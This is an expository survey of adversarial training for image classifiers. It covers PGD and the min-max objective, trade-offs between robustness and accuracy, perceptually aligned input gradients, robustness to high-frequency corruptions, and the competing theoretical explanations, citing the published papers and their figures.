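# Side benefits of adversarial training: interpretable features and robustness to high-frequency corruptions

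## Adversarial training and the two benefits claimed for it

Adversarial training trains a neural network on inputs that an algorithm has altered to make the network fail. At each step, the algorithm looks for the most damaging alteration within a fixed size limit, and the network learns from the altered input and its correct label. Researchers developed the method to defend image classifiers against deliberate attacks, but in 2018 and 2019 they reported two unintended effects. The networks' gradients and internal features looked more meaningful to people than those of ordinary networks, and the networks were more robust to random noise and some other kinds of image damage that mostly affect fine detail. Networks trained this way are called robust models, and those trained only on unaltered data are called standard models.

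### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a photograph of a panda to GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, which labelled it a panda with 57.7% confidence. When they moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the change is too small for an ordinary 8-bit PNG file to store.

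Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose the model has *n* inputs and its weights have an average size of *m*. If every input shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum increases by ε·*m*·*n*. The total change grows with the number of inputs even though each input moves by only ε, and a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. Random noise of the same size does far less harm because the changes it makes to the sum mostly cancel out.

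Deep networks are not linear, but "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argued that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work. The gradient of the loss (a measure of how wrong the network's answer is) replaces the weights. The attack computes that gradient for every pixel value, keeps only its sign, and multiplies by ε. This one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, produced the gibbon misclassification.

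### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attack inside that goal. For a training set of *N* images it becomes:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\; x_i+\delta_i,\; y_i)$$

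Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ its label, θ the network's weights, *L* the loss, $\delta_i$ a change to that image and 𝒮 the set of permitted changes. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, but with the loss computed on the attacked images. If the loss were close to zero under the worst permitted change to each image, no permitted change could fool the network on those images.

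For a deep network the inner problem has many local maxima and no practical exact solution. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the sign step many times:

1. Start at a random point within the permitted set around the training image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
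4. Bring any value that has left the permitted range back to the edge of that range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then update the network's weights on the resulting image, using the original label.

In symbols, for one image *x* with label *y*, steps 2 to 4 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

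where Π stands for the projection. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, the authors used seven steps of size 2 with a limit of 8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. A pixel with the value 100 may therefore end anywhere between 92 and 108. If it starts at 97 and the gradient points upwards every time, it climbs to 99, 101 and so on until it reaches 108, and the projection holds it there.

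PGD finds a local maximum of the loss, so an input with higher loss could exist elsewhere in the permitted set. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The searches ended in many different places, but the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this, but did not prove, that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The outer step also lacks a full guarantee. Danskin's theorem shows that updating the weights at the worst-case input lowers the outer objective, but it assumes smooth functions and an exact inner solution, and neither assumption holds for deep networks. In practice, the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

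The repeated steps were important. A network trained with the one-step attack at larger limits overfitted to the narrow family of images that this attack produces and had no resistance to PGD.

### Budgets, two kinds of accuracy, and the costs

Most work defines the permitted set of changes by a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a perturbation budget ε that the norm may not exceed. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

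The two norms allow quite different attacks. For CIFAR-10, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, used an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and an L2 budget of 0.314, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Moving all 3,072 values by 4/255 produces a change with an L2 length of about 0.87, which exceeds the L2 budget. An attacker who used the whole L2 budget on one value could move it by about 80/255, twenty times the L-infinity limit. Both norms are rough proxies for what people fail to notice. A slight rotation leaves a picture's content intact but can exceed either budget, so robustness to norm-bounded changes does not guarantee robustness to rotations.

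Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a worst-case change within the budget. Nobody can check every permitted change, so published figures usually give accuracy under one attack, and the true robust accuracy may be lower. The figure depends on the attack used. For example, the 2017 CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues classified 56.1% of images correctly under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

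On unaltered images the same model reached 87.3%, while the same architecture reached 95.2% with ordinary training. This loss of standard accuracy is the best-documented drawback of the method. With seven attack steps, training also takes roughly eight times as much computation, because each weight update needs seven gradient computations before the usual one. Robust models may also need more data, and they need larger networks. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image.

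Tsipras and colleagues argued that the loss of accuracy may be unavoidable for some problems, and they proved it for an artificial one. In their example, one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and a large number of other features are each shifted very slightly towards the correct label. Averaging these weak features gives a classifier that is right more than 99% of the time. But an attacker with an L-infinity budget of twice that shift can push every weak feature to the wrong side, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to below 1%. Any classifier with at least 99% standard accuracy on this distribution has at most 19% robust accuracy against this attacker, however much data it learns from. Whether photographs are similar enough to this example for the result to apply has to be tested by experiment. The experiments in the paper give some support, since adversarial training reduced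 standard accuracy when training examples were plentiful, but it improved standard accuracy when they were scarce, most clearly on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

### Input gradients and the claim about interpretability

An input gradient is the derivative of a network's loss, or of its score for one class, with respect to each input value. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, showed how to turn it into a picture. They began, again, with a linear model. If the score for a class is $w^{\top}I + b$ for an image $I$, the size of each weight in $w$ directly gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network has no such fixed weights. Close to one particular image $I_0$, however, a linear function approximates its score $S_c$, and the weights of that function are the derivative

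$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A single backward pass through the network computes the derivative of the class score with respect to every colour channel of every pixel. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative, kept the largest of the three channels at each pixel, and arranged the results in the shape of the image to form a saliency map. The bright pixels are those where a tiny change would move the class score most. The map only describes tiny changes to one image, so it doesn't show what would happen if, say, the panda were removed from the photograph.

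PGD computes the same kind of derivative in its second step, so a picture of the loss gradient also shows where an attack would push first. This raises the question of how training a network against such attacks affects that picture.

Tsipras and colleagues reported, under the heading of "unexpected benefits", that the gradients of robust models follow edges and other features that people notice, while those of standard models look like noise. They reasoned that the changes permitted in adversarial training are small enough for people to ignore, so a network that must ignore them too should end up relying on features that people also rely on. They called these experiments exploratory. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier remarked in passing that adversarial training on MNIST made a network's weights "more localized and interpretable". Neither training objective included a term for how gradients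 or weights should look.

"Interpretable" is a slippery word here, because the literature uses it for three properties that need not occur together.

- **Recognisable to people.** A gradient or feature is interpretable in this sense if a person looking at it sees something familiar, such as the outline of a dog.
- **Faithful to the model.** An explanation is interpretable in this sense if it correctly describes what the network uses to reach its answer.
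- **Easy to take apart.** A network is interpretable in this sense if researchers can separate its computation into components and say what each one does.

A standard model's gradient is noisy and unreadable, but it accurately describes how the score responds to tiny changes in the input. Edge-detection software can draw a crisp panda from the panda photograph without using any classifier, so a recognisable picture does not necessarily reveal anything about a network. A model with clear input gradients may also still mix many unrelated features in each of its internal units, which would make it hard to analyse.

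The observations of Tsipras and colleagues concern recognisability, as does a broader statement in the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020). Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues wrote that robust networks seem "easier to understand from a human perspective", meaning that the networks' internal representations seem closer to human intuitions. They treated even this as unconfirmed, but noted that a great deal of research already relied on it.

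### Spatial frequency and the claim about corruptions

The second claim is about ordinary damage to images, such as noise or blur, with no attacker involved. It is usually stated in terms of spatial frequency, which describes how quickly brightness and colour change across an image. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as the darkening of a sky or the broad patch of colour that makes up a cow, while high frequencies carry rapid changes between neighbouring pixels, such as hair, fine texture, sharp edges and film grain. The Fourier transform splits any image into a sum of striped wave patterns, from very wide stripes to very narrow ones, so that one can remove some frequencies and keep the rest.

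In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) filtered ImageNet photographs to extremes. Pictures with only the lowest frequencies looked like "simple globs of color", while those with only the highest were nearly invisible until rescaled. Networks trained and tested on these pictures still reached more than 30% accuracy on the low-frequency versions and about 50% on the high-frequency ones, across a thousand classes. Fine detail that people barely perceive evidently carries a lot of information about a photograph's content, and a standard model can use it.

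Natural photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, and Yin and colleagues use "high" and "low" relative to that distribution. Gaussian noise counts as a high-frequency corruption because it spreads evenly over all frequencies. Fog and reduced contrast count as low-frequency corruptions because they mainly change broad areas of the picture.

The claim itself predates the language of frequencies. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, derived it from geometry. Take a linear model that makes errors at a rate μ, below one half, when someone adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to an image. The distance *d* from the clean image to the nearest error is then

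$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error lies at a distance of about 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies 5.54 away, more than twenty times as far. A small error rate in large random noise thus already implies that a tiny worst-case change exists. The relation also runs the other way, so a method that pushes errors further from clean images should reduce errors in noise.

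Ford and colleagues found that real networks come close to this formula and that, as predicted, the robust CIFAR-10 model released by Mądry's group handled noise better than its standard counterpart. It also handled blur better, but did worse with fog and reduced contrast. The prediction failed for the group's robust MNIST model, which resisted small attacks but was no better with noise. Ford and colleagues described this model as a special case where the assumption of linearity breaks down. They also credited Hendrycks and Dietterich with observing in 2018, on a reduced version of ImageNet, that adversarial training helps against common corruptions.

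Yin and colleagues then proposed that the results were mixed because adversarial training makes a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones, which helps when the damage is in fine detail and hurts otherwise. Their paper shares two authors, Gilmer and Cubuk, with the earlier one by Ford and colleagues, so it is more a follow-up than an independent confirmation. The early evidence on adversarial training was also narrow. Ford and colleagues had to leave it out of their ImageNet experiments because no suitably robust model was publicly available.

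## Input gradients that people can read

A perceptually aligned gradient is an input gradient that traces features people recognise as belonging to the class. The term comes from Kaur, Cohen and Lipton's *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019). In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju noted that later papers used it for somewhat different things. Some researchers plot the gradient for a single image and inspect the plot. Others follow the gradient for many steps, altering the image each time to raise a class's score, and inspect the final image. The second test is more demanding because the gradient has to stay meaningful on altered images unlike anything in the training data.

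### Gradient pictures and large-budget attacks

Tsipras and colleagues did both on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which merges some of ImageNet's thousand classes into nine broad ones such as dogs, birds and insects. They barely processed the gradient pictures. For MNIST, they coloured positive and negative values differently. For the photographs, they clipped values to within three standard deviations of the mean and rescaled them to fit the display. The edges visible in the robust models' gradients were therefore present in the raw values. Researchers had previously needed extra techniques to get anything readable from standard networks.

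They then ran PGD on test images with budgets that were mostly much larger than those used in training (pixel values run from 0 to 1):

| Dataset | L-infinity budget in training | L-infinity budget for the pictures | L2 budget in training | L2 budget for the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.125 | 0.314 | 4.7 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.25 | 1 | 40 |

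An L2 budget of 40 allows a typical change of only about 0.1 in each of the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour photograph, but that is enough to repaint parts of the picture. On MNIST, the L-infinity budget stayed at its training value because that was already so large.

The attack maximized the loss and had no target class. On standard models it produced what looked like noisy copies of the original, while on robust models it produced features of a different class, and people could often mistake the result for a real example of that class. Tsipras and colleagues also used this result to argue against the common suspicion that a defended network resists attacks only because its gradients are useless to an attacker. Following a robust model's gradient eventually led to another class, so its gradients evidently carry usable information.

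Finally, Tsipras and colleagues blended each original image with its attacked version in varying proportions. The blends formed a smooth and plausible sequence from one class to the other, similar to those from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. They conjectured that the sequences are similar because GANs and adversarial training both solve a min-max problem, but they didn't test this.

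All of this evidence is visual. The paper shows gradients for ten randomly chosen images per dataset, which makes cherry-picking less likely, but it includes no measure of alignment and no study with human raters.

### Putting alignment into numbers

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, proposed a simple measure. Let *x* be the image, written as a list of pixel values, and *g*(*x*) the gradient of the predicted class's score. The alignment is

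$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x,\, g(x)\rangle|}{\|g(x)\|}$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the image and the gradient value by value and adding up the products, and the double bars mean Euclidean length. Dividing by the gradient's length means that only its direction matters. Alignment is highest when the gradient is a scaled copy of the image and zero when the two are at right angles.

For a linear classifier with two classes, alignment and robustness are equal. Such a classifier computes ⟨*x*, *z*⟩ for a fixed list of weights *z* and chooses the class by the sign of the result, so its gradient is *z* everywhere. The shortest way to change the sign is to move the image along *z* or against it, and each unit of distance changes the score by ‖*z*‖. The nearest misclassified point is therefore |⟨*x*, *z*⟩|/‖*z*‖ away, which is exactly the alignment α(*x*). For example, if an image has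 two pixels with the values 3 and 4, the boundary is 3 away with the weights (1, 0) and 5 away with the weights (3, 4). No weights can put the boundary farther away than 5, the length of the image itself, so weights that match the image are the most robust.

Deep networks have bias terms, constants that each unit adds to its input, and these break the equality. Etmann and colleagues considered networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. They proved that the score of such a network is ⟨*x*, *g*(*x*)⟩ plus a term β that collects the effects of the biases and stays constant close to the image. From this they derived the bound

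$$\tilde\rho(x) \;\le\; \alpha^{\dagger}(x) + \frac{|\beta^{\dagger}|}{\|g^{\dagger}\|}$$

Here $\tilde\rho$ is what the distance to the nearest error would be if the network were linear around the image. The daggers mark quantities computed from the difference between the predicted class's score and that of its closest rival. If the network has no biases, the last term is zero and the two sides are equal. With biases, a robust network may have a large bias term instead of high alignment, and high alignment does not guarantee robustness. α† can also differ from the plain α, because the gradient of one class's score can point in a different direction from the gradient of the difference.

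An experiment tested how much this matters in practice, using 16 networks trained on MNIST and seven copies of ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image classifier, fine-tuned on ImageNet. The networks were trained with a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient rather than with adversarial training, and varying the penalty's weight produced different levels of robustness. Each network was then attacked on 1,000 test images. The median alignment rose with the median robustness on both datasets, although on MNIST it levelled off among the most robust networks, at around the point where the bias terms became important.

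When individual images were compared on MNIST, those with high alignment were also those on which the network was most robust. On ImageNet there was no visible correlation between images. Etmann and colleagues had a statistical explanation for the rising ImageNet median. The products of image and gradient were scattered around zero, and since α ignores their sign, its median measures the width of the scatter, which was greater in more robust networks. So the relation on ImageNet holds between networks, and one cannot use the alignment of a particular photograph to judge how robust the network is on it.

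The measure is also a rough proxy for what people see. It compares the gradient with the whole image regardless of the class, so a gradient that copied the background would score well, and so would a photographic negative. On MNIST the background pixels are zero and add nothing to the product, so correctly marking where a missing stroke would turn a 3 into an 8 would not raise a gradient's score. The value also changes with the colour space and the way pixel values are normalised, as Etmann and colleagues acknowledged.

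Srinivas and colleagues compared the classifier's gradient with a reference that depends on the class. For each image, they used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, to estimate the direction in which an image of a given class becomes more probable. This direction is called the score of the distribution (it is unrelated to a classifier's class score). They compared the score with the gradient using LPIPS, a measure of perceptual similarity based on the activations of another network, AlexNet. This method uses two trained networks in place of human viewers, and the researchers call the score a proxy. But LPIPS has agreed well with human judgements of similarity, and it allows many networks to be compared in the same way.

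### How much robustness is needed

Adversarial training with the usual budgets lowers standard accuracy, so it matters whether readable gradients require the full budget. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, a short workshop paper, trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with four L-infinity budgets and attacked them with ten steps of PGD:

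| Training budget | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack, ε = 4/255 | Accuracy under attack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard model) | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

The gradients of all four adversarially trained networks followed the original images, even those of the network trained at 1/255, which had almost no resistance to the strongest attack. An attack that Aggarwal and colleagues ran with a budget of 32/255 turned a cat into a dog and a frog into a deer, while the standard model's images only became noisy. On these figures, a network can have aligned gradients with no loss of standard accuracy. But the baseline was rather weak. The standard CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2%, so a better-trained comparison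 model might have revealed a loss of accuracy at small budgets too.

Alignment was again judged by looking at pictures, and measurements by Srinivas and colleagues suggest that it changes more gradually. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 to many levels of robustness and found that the similarity between the networks' input gradients and the diffusion model's score rose slowly, peaked at an intermediate level, and then fell. Gradients were not aligned in the least robust networks or in the most robust ones, whose accuracy had also dropped steeply. They saw the same rise on ImageNet, and both the rise and the decline on a version with 64-by-64-pixel images, where they pushed the training further.

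These findings are compatible. A network trained at 1/255 still classifies a third of CIFAR-10 images correctly under an attack four times as large, so it already differs noticeably from a standard model. The measurements show that more robustness does not always mean clearer gradients. A moderate perturbation budget seems to give the most readable gradients, and it reduces accuracy less than a larger one does.

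Aggarwal and colleagues found a similar optimum in a task with right answers. They trained ResNet-50 networks to classify bird photographs, used a standard technique to find the parts of each photograph that contributed most to the class, and drew a box around them. A box counted as correct if it overlapped sufficiently with one drawn by a person. The standard model located 60.4% of the birds, the model with the smallest of three budgets located 77.9%, and the one with the largest located 69.9%. Classification accuracy fell from 81.1% for the standard model to 78.7% with the smallest budget and 70.0% with the largest. The technique uses the network's internal activations rather than its input gradients, so the result supports the case for small budgets only indirectly.

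### Robustness from random noise

The gradient-penalty networks of Etmann and colleagues already suggest that adversarial training isn't the only way to get this effect. Tsipras and colleagues credited Ross and Doshi-Velez with finding in 2018 that penalizing input gradients made them more human-aligned in digit and character recognition. But such a penalty acts directly on the gradient, so perhaps it's unsurprising that the gradient looks different afterwards. Kaur and colleagues tested a method that doesn't explicitly involve input gradients.

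Randomized smoothing makes a classifier robust by averaging. It takes a base network *f*, adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, and averages the class probabilities:

$$\hat f_{\sigma}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x+\eta)\right]$$

The average cannot change abruptly when the image shifts slightly, because the noisy copies of the old and the new image largely overlap. This gives a guarantee that adversarial training lacks. If the two highest averaged probabilities are $p_1$ and $p_2$, no change to the image with an L2 length below

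$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

can alter the prediction. With σ = 0.5, $p_1$ = 0.9 and $p_2$ = 0.1, the guaranteed radius is about 0.64. In practice nobody can compute the average exactly, so one estimates it from a sample of noisy copies, and the guarantee then holds with high probability.

Kaur and colleagues used a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise but no adversarial examples. They altered images by taking 300 gradient steps towards a target class within an L2 budget of 40, estimating each gradient from 20 noisy copies. The images took on recognisable features of the target class, much as they did with an adversarially trained network, while an ordinary network again produced noise. The smoothed network could also generate pictures of a chosen class from blurry random seeds, though they often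 lacked overall coherence. For example, a picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

With noise of σ = 0.25, the procedure scattered features of the class across the picture, while at σ = 1 it tended to produce a single whole object. More noise also makes the classifier more robust and less accurate. When Kaur and colleagues replaced the base network with one trained adversarially for smoothing, which has much better robustness guarantees, the pictures looked about the same.

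This is a fairly strong argument that the effect comes from robustness in general. It also counts against the conjecture that readable gradients and GANs share a root in min-max training, since training on noise has no inner maximisation. However, averaging gradients over noisy copies is known to sharpen even a standard network's saliency maps, and the comparison did not use averaging for the ordinary network. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from training on noise and how much from averaging.

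Srinivas and colleagues later found the same rise and fall of alignment under three training methods (a gradient penalty, randomized smoothing and adversarial training), over ten random seeds. Their explanation, covered in the next section, is based on the directions in which robust networks become insensitive. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) reports less noisy saliency maps on CIFAR-10 for a network trained to keep its internal representation informative about the input under worst-case changes.

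### Training for aligned gradients directly

If robustness produces aligned gradients, the reverse might also be true. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020), an early attempt to exploit this, used an image's saliency map during training to imitate an adversarial perturbation. Robustness improved on four image datasets, and finer maps improved it more. Because the method imitates adversarial training, these results cannot establish that alignment itself caused the improvement.

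Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, designed their experiment to avoid this circularity. Their network saw only unaltered images. To the usual classification loss they added a term for every class *t*, which compares the gradient of that class's score with a target direction $g_t(x)$:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{t}\left(1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x f_t(x),\, g_t(x)\right)\right)$$

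The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, and it doesn't depend on their lengths. Shrinking a network's gradients is known to make it more robust on its own, and Etmann and colleagues had warned that an alignment penalty could work by shrinking them. The cosine doesn't directly reward shorter gradients, though training might still shorten them indirectly.

Nobody knows the correct target direction, so Ganz and colleagues tried several. The crude ones simply pointed from the current image towards a representative of the class, such as one arbitrary training image or the average of all of them. The most refined came from a diffusion model. By Bayes' rule,

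$$\nabla_x \log p(t\mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x\mid t) - \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

so one can take the direction that makes the image a more probable picture of class *t*, subtract the direction that makes it a more probable picture of anything, and keep what is specific to the class.

The networks were tested on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, using an L2 budget of 0.5 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The second network is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them with the attention mechanism that language models use.

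| Network and training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under L2 attack | Accuracy under L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, aligned to class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| ResNet-18, aligned to diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training (L-infinity) | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training (L2) | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
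| Transformer, standard | 80.51% | 0.87% | 0.01% |
| Transformer, aligned to class average | 78.98% | 13.73% | 0.17% |
| Transformer, aligned to diffusion model | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.10% |
| Transformer, adversarial training (L-infinity) | 62.20% | 42.80% | 24.62% |
| Transformer, adversarial training (L2) | 72.81% | 42.99% | 8.13% |

Training for alignment clearly produces robustness. On ResNet-18, it gave lower standard accuracy than adversarial training and lower accuracy under the kind of attack used in that training. When the L2 budget doubled to 1, however, the network aligned to the diffusion model kept 30.4% accuracy, against 18.8% for the one trained against L2 attacks. Alignment also did much better on STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images, where its standard accuracy was 74.8% against 55.0% for adversarial training with L2 attacks. The comparison is not quite even, because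 adversarial training needs a lot of data and the diffusion model supplies extra knowledge about what each class looks like.

Within their method, alignment and robustness increased together as Ganz and colleagues raised λ. Large-budget attacks produced more convincing pictures of the target class, and accuracy under ordinary attacks rose. Adding the alignment term to existing adversarial training raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under L2 attack slightly, from 60.8% to 61.7%. The correlation depends partly on visual judgment, because Ganz and colleagues measured robustness but assessed alignment by eye, stating that no quantitative measure of it existed.

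Training ResNet-18 to align every input gradient for a class with the same arbitrary photograph gave 46.6% accuracy under L2 attack, not far below the 55.4% it reached with targets from a diffusion model. The photograph contains little information about which parts of a given image matter, so much of the gain on ResNet-18 may come from making gradients resemble images at all. On the transformer, the same target gave only 15.5%, and most of the gain depended on the quality of the target.

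The transformer results are also evidence about how general the original observation is, since the other experiments described here used convolutional networks or did not depend on the architecture. Ganz and colleagues trained the transformer from scratch on a small dataset. Adversarial training worked poorly on it, and large-budget attacks on it produced less convincing pictures than those on the network trained for alignment. These results don't show that transformers lack the effect, because this one was also much less robust than the convolutional networks, and weak robustness alone could explain its poorer gradients.

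## Why training against attacks changes the gradients

Researchers have offered three main explanations for the readable gradients of robust models. According to the feature account, an attacker makes some predictive patterns useless, so a robust network stops using them. The penalty account treats the attack as a penalty on the size of the gradient. According to the manifold account, robust networks become insensitive to changes that never appear in natural images, so their gradients consist of changes that do appear. The feature and penalty accounts lead to the same conclusion for linear models but to different conclusions for deep networks, where each account explains only part of the evidence.

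### Features too weak to survive an attack

The artificial problem in which Tsipras and colleagues proved their limit on robust accuracy has two classes, with labels *y* = −1 and *y* = +1. Each example consists of one strong feature and *d* weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

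Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of just 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and it has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may shift every value by 2η, here 0.06, can move each weak feature's mean to the wrong side of zero, which gives the weak features exactly the distribution they would have in the other class. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so the same attack cannot change its sign.

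For a classifier with a standard error of at most δ, the theorem gives

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The factor *p*/(1−*p*) comes from examples on which the strong feature and the weak ones disagree. With *p* = 0.95, they disagree on 5% of unaltered examples, and in those cases the weak features are correct. The attack reverses the weak features, so under attack they disagree with the strong feature on the other 95% of examples, where the strong feature is correct. Natural disagreements look identical to those the attacker creates, so a classifier must treat them alike. Suppose it follows the strong feature in a fraction *q* of disagreements, and follows all the features when they agree. Its standard error is then 0.05*q* and its robust accuracy is 0.95*q*. A standard accuracy of 99% requires *q* to be at most 0.2, which limits robust accuracy to 19%. At 96% standard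 accuracy the limit is 76%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches 95% on both.

Tsipras and colleagues also showed which of these classifiers training produces. They analyzed a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to keep examples at a distance from the class boundary. When the weak features are slightly stronger (η of at least 4/√*d*), ordinary training produces a classifier with more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training sets the weight of every weak feature to zero. A linear model's input gradient is its weights, so the robust model's gradient is zero everywhere except at the strong feature. If deep networks behave similarly, the noise in a standard model's gradient comes from thousands of weak features, and it disappears when the network stops using them.

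Tsipras and colleagues found some support for this in real data. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens, one normally and one adversarially with an L-infinity budget of 0.2. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while the robust one gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold that depended on the budget. Some of the weak correlations were probably accidents of the sample. In *N* tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about √*N*, and ordinary training picks up such chance imbalances along with real regularities.

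A classifier trained in the ordinary way on only a few of the best-correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one. So the choice of features mattered here, whether or not it came from adversarial training. The exact accuracies are less reliable. The published table lists the robust classifier as 70.05% accurate on unaltered test digits and 74.65% accurate on attacked ones, which is impossible because an attacker can always leave a digit unchanged.

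The feature account is attractive mainly because it explains both the loss of standard accuracy and the change in the gradient. But it assumes the features are already known. In the artificial problem each feature is a separate input value, whereas in a photograph a feature is a pattern spread over many pixels, and the theorem gives no way to find it. A robust pattern also need not be one that people recognise. Tsipras and colleagues pointed out that people ignore the permitted changes too, but a person and a network can ignore the same changes and still attend to different features. For example, a network could resist every small attack while using a broad patch of background colour that no person would associate with the class.

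### The attack as a penalty

For a linear model, one can write down the effect of an attack exactly. Call $y\,w^{\top}x$ the margin of an example. It is positive when the model is right, and a larger margin means a more confident answer. An L-infinity attacker does the most damage by moving each input value by the full ε against the sign of its weight, so the margin falls by ε times the size of each weight:

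$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y\,w^{\top}(x+\delta) \;=\; y\,w^{\top}x \;-\; \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| \;=\; y\,w^{\top}x \;-\; \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, for logistic regression, training on worst-case perturbations penalizes the L1 norm of the weights, which is the sum of their absolute values. The penalty is ε per unit of absolute weight, regardless of which input the weight applies to.

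Suppose an example with label +1 has one feature of value 1 and weight 1, and a hundred features, each of value 0.1 and weight 0.05. The attack budget is 0.15.

| Features used | Margin without attack | L1 norm of the weights | Loss of margin under attack | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 101 | 1.5 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The strong one alone | 1.0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

The hundred weak features raise the ordinary margin by half but lower the worst-case margin. Each adds 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the margin, but an attack can subtract 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075. A feature raises the worst-case margin only if its value exceeds the attack budget. With a budget of 0.05, the weak features would be worth keeping, because the worst-case margin would be 1.2 with the full set and 0.95 with the strong feature alone.

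In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) defined a feature's strength as the average of *yx*ᵢ, its value multiplied by the label. They proved that, in single-layer models with a convex loss, each step of adversarial training shrinks the weights of features weaker than ε, on average, at a rate proportional to the gap between ε and their strength. The proof covers groups of features that are independent of all the others once the label is known, and it describes an average step rather than the final weights. Tsipras and colleagues saw the same threshold in the fives and sevens.

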